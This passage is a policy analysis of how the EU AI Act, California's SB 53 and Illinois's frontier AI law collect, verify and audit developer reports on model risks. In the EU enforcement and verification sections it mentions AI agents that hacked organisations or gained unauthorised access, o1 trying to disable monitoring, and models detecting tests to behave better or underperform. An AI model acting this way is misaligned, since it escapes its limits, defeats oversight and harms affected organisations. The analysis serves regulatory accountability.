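The company is the first to judge whether publication is "necessary". One could argue that it almost always is, because outside researchers find flaws that developers and officials miss. A company could reply that the AI Office already has the full report, so publishing a summary would be useful but not necessary, and the wording makes that reply hard to dismiss. The condition matters less for companies that California's law also covers, because they have to publish anyway.

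The Code also informs the public less directly, through independent evaluators. After release, signatories must give enough of these evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories cannot normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. There are exceptions where publication would itself increase the risk and for models that count as similarly safe.

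### Reading in order to act

The reports the EU requires are mainly for accountability. Officials read them to decide whether to question a company, investigate it or make it change something. For example, an official might doubt the Californian company's claim that its model cannot help amateurs make a pathogen.

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and further information. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
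2. If the answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk about which the evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
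4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access to the model and ignoring a measure under Article 93. The company can respond to the preliminary findings first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

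A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which would affect it far more than the fine under the Defense Production Act.

These powers could make reports more truthful, because the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer even if its model is safe. They could also make companies more guarded than they would have been with BIS, because a developer that admits a weakness in its safeguards knows the AI Office can open an investigation. The rule that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps, but officials can still investigate the facts in the report.

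### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission was receiving information from AI companies before it could fine them. On 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them, before the news became public, that their models had hacked other organisations, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

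The first formal requests for information followed in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission did not send the questions to every developer because her officials had already been in close contact with some of them.

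A separate set of requests, about copyright, went to companies that had not published their training summaries or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received them, but Virkkunen later put the number at about 20, along with about ten that received the safety questions. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported her figures and her confirmation that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

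Sources disagree about the date of the requests and how binding they were. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes such requests as legally binding. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and gives their title as "Simple request for information". His date fits better because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August.

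Euractiv reports that companies have a legal duty to supply the information, so "binding" accurately describes that duty. It also reports, however, that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not answering.

In September the Commission said it was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, so that it would not have to rely only on what developers told it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German outlet Heise, adds that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this.

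The Commission also drafted procedural rules for its investigations. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies under investigation would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

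The Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn, probably in two rounds. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions to October, citing unnamed people, while Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent specific questions on the Friday before 9 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the companies had been filing incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press, and she said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

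Her remarks are the best evidence so far of how the scheme works in practice. The incident reports did not give the regulator a full picture, but it had the power to demand the rest. Bloomberg reports that the Commission planned to take the next step, opening formal proceedings against both companies, in December or possibly January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing.

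By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall under these powers. That is not surprising after four months, but it means nobody has yet seen the later stages of the process in use.

### Staffing, secrecy and companies that did not sign

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter were among the first to warn that the AI Office had too few people. In a statement published with the final text, they praised the Office's staff but called for 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They wanted the Commission to recruit faster and pay more, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done to attract researchers from the leading companies. They also complained that urgent deadlines left nobody with the job of tracking where the technology was heading.

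The workload could grow quickly too. The drafters assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add measures of capability. If it did neither, officials could spend much of their time on reports about models that are no longer among the most dangerous.

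In response, besides building its own test environments, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, Mätzler reports. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the models were becoming harder to assess and that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the AI Office gave its Advisory Forum, which represents business and civil society among others, a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. That review is close to the work the drafters said nobody was doing. These steps are encouraging, but most still rely on having enough skilled officials to read the results.

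Secrecy is harder to answer because it is partly deliberate, as Model Reports can contain trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. But as with the answers BIS collected, outsiders cannot tell whether a report was thorough or whether officials challenged it. Outsiders may also know things that the Commission does not. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that independent researchers had revealed an incident involving OpenAI's agents and RubyGems, an online software registry, and that OpenAI had filed no formal report about it.

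Mätzler lists three channels that the AI Office has opened for such information: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a way for firms that build on a model to report problems. These should help officials learn what companies leave out, but they don't let customers or researchers see what the officials know.

Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act still applies to companies that do not sign, and Article 55 requires them to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission warns in its guidelines that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office knows less about what they do.

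This gives companies a reason to sign, but a company that does not sign is not bound by the Code's specific promises, such as reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days or sending a Model Report by launch. The Commission could argue that the Code shows what "without undue delay" means in practice, and a company could reply that a voluntary document cannot define a legal duty. No court has decided the point.

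The Commission also faces a political obstacle to using its strongest powers. Most of the leading developers are American, Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, and Bloomberg notes that formal investigations could raise tensions further. An order to withdraw a leading American model would also take it away from European businesses that depend on it. The Commission may find it easier to fine a company than to remove its model, even though removal would do more to stop an immediate danger.

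## Publishing some information and filing the rest: California's SB 53

Under SB 53, developers publish some reports and send others to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The law does not let any official take a model off the market, whereas the European Commission can.

### The case for "trust but verify"

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. It would have created a state board for frontier models, required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security",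 because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they delivered *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

In that report, Bommasani and colleagues argue from the history of industries where companies knew more than the public about the dangers of their products. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 they paid for public statements stressing that the evidence was uncertain. The first regulation, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", after the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Lawsuits eventually made the evidence public, and a settlement in 1998 cost the four largest companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

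The "verify" in "trust but verify" comes from this history, which shows that a company can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. Bommasani and colleagues think outside checks can also help careful developers, because a company that has published its safety practices, and whose claims outsiders have confirmed, should be less exposed to lawsuits.

The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. Outside researchers could study smokers without the industry's help, and by 1954 the American Cancer Society had found a death rate 52% higher among them. Outsiders cannot study a model that only its developer's staff use. If anything, this strengthens the argument for making developers disclose what they find about such models, but it also makes their disclosures harder to check.

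The legislature's findings list accountability, competition and public trust as expected benefits of transparency. Competition is the least obvious of the three. Senator Scott Wiener argued in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the leading developers had already promised to test their models and write safety rules, and that turning those promises into duties would create a level playing field. Anthropic, which supported the bill, similarly wrote to the legislature that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models might face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

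### Which companies owe what

The law has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, so a small laboratory that a rich company controls is in the upper tier. The table sorts the law's main duties by recipient, using the enacted text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

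| Recipient | Information | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Online at all times, with a review at least once a year |
| The public | Revised framework, with the reasons for the change | Large frontier developers | Within 30 days of a material change |
| The public | Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
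| The public | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Large frontier developers | In the same transparency report |
| OES | Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| OES | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| An appropriate authority, such as the police | Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovering the risk |

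Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected to the revenue test. They argued that small companies can build risky models too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Bommasani and colleagues also advise against thresholds based on developer size. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but it conceded in its findings that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law.

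The penalties also depend on the tier. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or file what the law requires, makes certain false statements or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue has to report an incident but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't. This gap matters little while few companies of that size can afford to train a frontier model, but it will matter more if compute becomes cheaper.

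$1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. The trade groups still called the sum excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies get 60 days to correct a mistake before facing a penalty. The final law has no such grace period, though the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

### What anyone can read

The framework must cover ten topics, all concerned with "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or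 evading the control of its developer or user. The definition would exclude a chatbot that helped a fraudster steal a few million dollars or a model that gave patients bad medical advice.

SB 53 requires a company to describe, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and manages the risks of internal use. Within those requirements, the company decides what to promise. The law does not set a maximum for thresholds or a minimum number of outside assessors, so a company that rarely used outside assessors could say so and still comply.

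Once the company has published its framework, though, it has to follow it. This is the strongest part of the published half of the law, because it lets the Attorney General enforce a statement of policy. It also gives the company a reason to write vaguely, since it is hard to prove that a company broke an imprecise promise. Trade groups argued in their letters that a developer should not have to keep using a safeguard named in its framework if a better one becomes available. The law addresses this by letting the company change its framework at any time, as long as it explains any material change.

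The basic transparency report contains little about risk. It gives the company's website and a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. All of this can go in a system card, so a developer that already publishes detailed cards may have little to add.

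A company must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available for others to use, but giving the model to outside testers does not count. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year, to write software or to help train its next model, without publishing anything specific to that model. Readers could learn from the company's framework how the company approaches the risks of internal use, but not what it found about that model.

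Developers can also redact the documents they publish. For example, a developer might remove the names of the pathogens it used in a test and explain that it did so to protect public safety. It must keep the full version but does not have to send it to anyone. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, so the Attorney General would presumably have to get those copies through an investigation or a lawsuit.

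The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, thought the redaction rule still revealed too much, because describing what a company has removed might point attackers or rivals towards the removed information. The final wording addresses part of this objection, since a company need only describe a redaction as far as its security and other concerns allow. Readers therefore depend on the company's judgment about how much it can safely explain.

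### What only the state receives

An incident report to OES can be very short. On the form, a company gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to report much more. In California, a company that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

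Trade groups complained that the 15-day deadline was too rigid because a company might not know all the facts by then. That objection would be more convincing if the company had to complete a full investigation in that time, but the form requires only a brief account, which the company can correct later.

The 24-hour rule is instead meant to bring a fast response to danger. When the Assembly committee added it in July 2025, it reasoned that the police and similar authorities could respond faster than the office that collected the reports. It gave the example of a developer discovering that its model had helped someone make a biological weapon. The company chooses the appropriate authority for the danger and must still file with OES within 15 days.

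Members of the public can also report incidents to OES. The agency must review what developers send, but reviewing the public's reports is optional. The law does not expressly give OES the power to demand documents from a company or ask it further questions, both of which the European Commission can do.

The public has very limited access to these filings. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from whistleblowing employees from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone ask to see a state agency's documents. The state constitution requires the legislature to justify such a restriction, and the legislature said the information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if released.

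OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but they have no duty to do so. For example, if a report described a flaw that put hospitals at risk, OES would decide whether to alert the state's health officials.

Internal-use summaries are shared even less widely. OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause on passing reports to other agencies does not mention them. The text does not make clear whether the Attorney General, who enforces the law, could see them routinely. Companies must summarise "any assessment" they make, so a developer whose framework promised few assessments of internal use would have few summaries to file.

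From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report that anonymises and combines information on the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. So few companies train frontier models that if OES described three incidents in any detail, people in the industry could probably guess which companies were involved. OES may therefore have to choose between giving useful detail and keeping the names secret. The law does not require OES's report to cover the internal-use summaries.

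Under SB 53, OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent for incident reporting if its standards are at least as strict and it aims to deal with catastrophic risk. A developer could then choose to follow the federal rules instead, even if they did not require it to report anything to California. Breaking the federal standard after making that choice would also violate SB 53, so a voluntary federal guideline could in principle become binding on the companies that opted into it.

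### How the internal-use assessments left the public file

The bill's last two months provide the clearest evidence that legislators were choosing who would receive the information. The version before the Assembly committee on 16 July 2025 would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, with redactions. The committee wrote in its analysis that the most serious risks might appear well before a model's release, and that publication would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" prepare for them.

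At the same hearing Wiener agreed to add annual independent audits. The auditor would have checked whether a company had followed its own safety rules and identified any passages too unclear to judge, which would have discouraged vague drafting. A short summary would have gone to the Attorney General. The committee compared a system without audits to a teacher who lets students grade their own exams. It delayed the requirement until 2030 because commenters on a draft of the California Report had warned that there were too few qualified AI auditors.

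Amendments of 5 September changed both of these provisions and several others.

| Subject | Version of July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from internal use | Developers publish their assessments, with redactions | Large developers file summaries confidentially with OES |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General | To OES |
| A model reaching one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable as an incident | Not an incident in itself |
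| Compliance with the company's own safety rules | Independent audit every year from 2030 | No audit |
| Report on a new model | Results and the reasoning behind them | Summaries of assessments and results |
| Highest penalty | $10 million for a repeated, knowing and dangerous violation | $1 million |

The committee's second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, states that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names the opponents, mostly business and technology associations, but does not say which of them asked for which change. The letters it quotes offer some clues. The Chamber of Progress had argued that detailed public reports would help attackers and weaken a company's competitive position. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had compared publishing security practices to a bank putting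 the positions of its cameras online, and wanted more of the information kept confidential.

Those arguments could explain why the internal-use assessments moved out of public view, although the quoted passages were mainly about frameworks and transparency reports. It is less clear why the audits were dropped, since the quoted letters contain no such request and the committee gives no separate explanation. The most likely reason is doubt about whether there were enough competent auditors, but the 2030 start date was meant to address that.

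The trade groups also objected to confidential filing. They called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that OES would need strong protection against criminals and foreign adversaries. BIS would have faced the same security problem with its survey responses.

The amendment on internal use changed what developers disclose as well as who receives it. Under the July text, anyone could have read a redacted assessment and disputed its method. Now OES receives only a summary, so the state gets less than the public would have. The committee changed its explanation to match. Its September analysis still said that the most serious risks may come before release, but dropped the sentence about helping experts and the public. In July the committee had promised a "holistic" transparency framework, and in September it promised one that would give "some insight".

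Moving incident reports from the Attorney General, who brings lawsuits, to OES, which prepares for emergencies, also suggests a change of purpose. The committee had already asked in July whether the Attorney General was the right person to respond quickly to an urgent threat. Sending the reports to OES makes sense if the aim is situational awareness, but it means the agency that receives them first cannot bring a case.

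Defenders of the final version can argue that confidentiality makes companies franker, as it might have done with BIS's surveys, and that Anthropic supported the bill as amended. But frankness is hard to confirm when no auditor or outside expert sees what they file. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the law for having "no systematic way to verify compliance", and expects enforcement to rely on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was campaigning against using SB 53 as the national standard, so it had a reason to stress the law's weaknesses, but the law's text supports it on this point. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

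### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its effect on published documents is hard to measure because, as Anthropic told legislators, the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did. A new system card in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law changed anything. Better evidence would come from companies that had published little before, or from the reasons developers gave for weakening a framework.

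The filings are even harder to assess, because until 2027 OES does not have to report on incidents or disclose how many reports it has received. Outsiders have no official figures for judging whether companies are reporting too little or whether OES has done anything in response.

The most detailed study of how California should apply the law is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November 2026. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report. The study presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma, in which governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules and governments that wait may leave people unprotected. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. By the time the study was written, models had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases,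 so risks that had been hypothetical were now documented.

They identify three early decisions that will shape the law for years: which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming information about incidents.

California's Department of Technology has to advise on which companies the law covers by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can confirm this. Only the legislature can amend the definitions, so the department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update them by regulation, which would have been faster but given one official more power over who is covered.

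No agency has clear authority over the level of detail in frameworks. SB 53 lets OES write regulations only about federal equivalents. If a company published a framework too general to be useful, the Attorney General could argue in court that it did not meet the law's requirements, or officials could try to persuade the company to improve it. Either would probably be slower than issuing a rule.

Sorting incident reports depends mainly on staff and expertise, because OES has to tell from a short statement whether a failure is minor or the start of something dangerous. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined OES, which should help. Two others who worked on the report joined AI companies after finishing that work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author who also co-led the group behind the California Report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI.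 The state is recruiting from a small group of specialists whom the companies it oversees also want to hire.

Ziosi and her co-authors say California's approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. That is generous, because the bill's audit requirement was removed before it passed. Their own recommendations show that much remains to be done. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI could fully automate AI research and so improve itself very quickly. Much of that automated research would happen inside companies before any release, a stage at which SB 53 requires them to send OES only summaries.

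Newsom's signing statement presented SB 53 as a blueprint, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Ziosi et al. report that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In 2027, legislators in all three states will have the first OES report to learn from. If it lists no incidents, they will not know whether nothing serious happened, companies failed to report, or the events of 2026 did not meet the law's definition.

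## Verification: how a report can be checked

If California's first annual report lists no incidents, only a check on the companies could establish why. The check has to determine whether what each company reported is true, whether the company left anything out, such as a test that went badly, and whether every company that owed a report sent one.

False statements are usually easier to investigate than omissions or failures to file, because they give the checker a specific claim to test. An official who reads that a training run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP can ask for the records behind the figure. To find an omission, the official has to guess what else the company knows. To find a company that never filed, the official needs information from outside the reporting system, such as chip sales, electricity records or a tip from an employee.

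The table compares the tools each recipient could use. The column for a security agency describes the powers behind the 2024 BIS proposal.

| Question | Security agency (BIS) | Regulator (European Commission) | Outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the report true? | Demand records, inspect premises, take sworn testimony | Demand documents, test the model, request its source code | Test the released model |
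| Is it complete? | Ask follow-up questions, subpoena further records | Ask for more test samples, compare the file with complaints | Compare it with rivals' reports and the company's earlier ones |
| Did everyone report? | Survey companies, demand records from chip and power suppliers | Classify a model whose developer did not notify it | Check public lists, look for models released without a report |

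California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) doesn't fit any of these columns. It has no express power to question companies, so it would mostly have to check their filings as an outside reader would.

### Checking a compute figure

Compute is the easiest item to check because it leaves physical traces. Chips cost money, take up space and use electricity. Anyone can estimate the compute of a training run by multiplying together the number of chips, the maximum speed of each chip, the length of the run in seconds, and the utilisation, which is the average share of their maximum speed that the chips achieve.

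Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each of which can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, and the run achieves 35% utilisation. The speed and utilisation figures are illustrative, since chips and training methods vary.

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than five times the EU's threshold, so the company would have to notify the Commission. It is only about half the 10^26 operations in the BIS proposal and in California's law. The cluster's theoretical maximum is 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the level at which BIS wanted owners to report. The company would need 100,000 of these chips to reach that level. So under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have received no notice of either the model or the cluster.

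Some of the four numbers are easier to verify than others. Purchase records or a site inspection can establish the number of chips, and the manufacturer publishes their maximum speed. But chips that can skip calculations involving zeros may have a second, higher rating, so the proposal in the Federal Register specified performance "without sparsity". A checker who used a rating twice as high would get 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the company was over the American threshold.

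Electricity records help check when the cluster was running. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the cluster needs about 30 megawatts. The power company's records would show when that demand began and ended, but not whether the chips were training one model, training several or answering customers' questions.

Utilisation is the hardest number for outsiders to check, because the best evidence is in the company's own logs. An agency that can demand those logs can check the figure, but a journalist who knows only the size of the cluster has to guess.

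A wrong guess about utilisation matters more when the model is close to a threshold. After 90 days, the EU's threshold applies at any utilisation above about 6%, so the Commission would reach the right answer even with a very poor estimate. The company would need about 64% utilisation to reach California's threshold. A checker's estimate could be far too high or too low without changing the result.

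Further training can make the estimate much more sensitive. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a model's total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The company in the example needs another 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 10^26, which would take the same cluster about 75 days at the same utilisation. The table shows the total if training continues for 80 days.

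| Utilisation | After 90 days of initial training | After 80 more days of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.9 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 4.7 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.18 × 10^26 |

An estimate of 35% puts the model just over California's threshold, and an estimate of 30% puts it clearly under. A company that wanted to avoid the law would have a reason to prefer the lower figure, and nobody without the company's logs could disprove that estimate.

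Even with perfect logs, people could disagree about which computing to count. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts, which can take substantial computing. The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning seems broad enough to include this, but a developer might argue that only adjusting the weights is training. The definition also does not mention abandoned trial runs or computing used to produce synthetic training data.

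The BIS proposal was less clear about later training. It defined training to include reinforcement learning, but applied the threshold to a "training run" and did not specify whether a second run on the same model would count towards the first. The company in the example could have argued that it had conducted two runs, each below the threshold.

California's law also covers a company that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. If the company in the example had planned all 170 days from the beginning, it would have been a frontier developer from the first day. The plan would probably appear in its budget, which an outsider would not see.

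### Finding a company that never filed

The Defense Production Act gave BIS more scope to check reports than the proposed rule used. The president can demand information under the Act from "any person", not just AI developers. BIS could in principle have asked chip makers who their largest customers were and then asked those customers what they were training.

From 1 January 2027, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. Developers must renew the statement every year, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency publishes a list of those that have filed. The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's.

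If a company releases a very capable model and is not on the list, a journalist can ask why. The list is less useful for checking a company that uses its model only internally, because outsiders may not know the model exists. A developer that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company the rule covers.

SB 53 has no register, so the nearest equivalent in California is the published safety framework. If a company hasn't published one, either the law doesn't cover it or the company is breaking the law. An outsider would need to know the company's revenue and compute to tell which.

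### Why capabilities are harder to check

The amount of compute used in a training run does not change between checks, but a model's test score can, because it also depends on the test conditions. Checking a score therefore requires access to the right version of the model and a full account of the method.

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. If testers give it one attempt, it will probably fail. If they give it ten independent attempts and count any success, it has about a 65% chance of passing (1 − 0.9^10). Two honest companies with equally capable models could therefore report success rates of 10% and 65%. The 65% figure may be the better guide to danger when an attacker can keep trying, and the 10% figure when a failed attempt would alert the victim.

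Small numbers of test runs can also miss rare behaviour. In a test described in its system card, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable monitoring in 5% of cases. A checker who ran a test like that 20 times would have about a 36% chance of seeing no attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the checker would need 59 runs, or about 3,000 if the behaviour occurred once in a thousand runs. A company that ran too few tests could therefore report truthfully that it had found no such behaviour.

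Test results also depend on the prompts, tools and time that testers give the model. A model may fail to write a working attack in one attempt but succeed when it can run its code and correct the errors. Repeated failures may therefore only mean that nobody has found the right method, whereas one success disproves a company's claim that its model cannot do something.

Repeating a developer's test may not verify the result if the model can detect that it is being tested. Test scenarios can look artificial, and a model that detects this might behave better than in ordinary use, or perform worse on purpose. A checker who copied the test exactly would then get the same misleading result and appear to confirm it.

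One way to check whether a model behaves differently when tested is to compare its behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in real use. Another is to look in its written reasoning for suggestions that it is being tested, although that reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. The developer holds most of this material. Outsiders can test only what the company makes available, usually a version with safeguards that hide some of the model's abilities. The Commission is in a stronger position because it has the right to request access to the model itself.

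The best alternative for outsiders is to compare companies' reports. If two companies release similar models and only one reports a dangerous ability, readers have good reason to question the other's report. But the difference could come entirely from how the companies tested their models. SB 53 does not require companies to use the same tests or to publish more than summaries of their assessments. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That will make them easier to collect and compare, but readers still won't know how a test was run if the summary leaves that out.

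### Independent auditors

An auditor can read a company's internal records without making them public or handing them all to the government. Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires outside audits, as the Illinois law does. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that those two states ask large developers to describe how they use third parties. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), calls the Illinois law a significant change from self-reported compliance and compares it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires outside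 audits of large online platforms.

The company has to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. This fills part of the gap left by California's law, under which no outsider routinely sees what a company has redacted. The company can impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting notes and copies. Those rules could protect dangerous information but also make it hard to check a complicated calculation or reconsider a finding later.

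The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and set out the audit method. The report also names everyone who worked on the audit and discloses any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. The law gives those officials a right to see only the redacted copy, so the auditor knows more than the state about what was redacted.

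The Act's text limits the audit to compliance with "this Section", which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks and the ban on misleading statements. Latham & Watkins describes the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the Act's requirements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to confirm that the company reported every incident. The auditor would probably still look at how the company handles incidents, because the framework has to describe this and the company has to follow its framework.

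The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good. A company that set its danger thresholds too high could follow them exactly and receive a clean report. The audit would show that the company had kept its commitments, which is valuable, but readers would have to judge for themselves whether those commitments were adequate.

### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois the company chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the results. A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

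These rules prevent the most obvious kinds of corruption, but the auditor may still want the company's business next year. The law does not stop a company that receives a critical report from switching to an auditor it expects to be gentler. Few firms have the necessary expertise, and because there are few developers to hire them, losing one client could be costly. Publication offers some protection, because readers can see when a company changes its auditor and what the previous one found.

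Illinois could have chosen and paid the auditors itself. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, so it could have collected the audit fees the same way. The state would then have needed enough expertise to choose good auditors, and companies would probably have objected to giving their secrets to a firm they had not selected.

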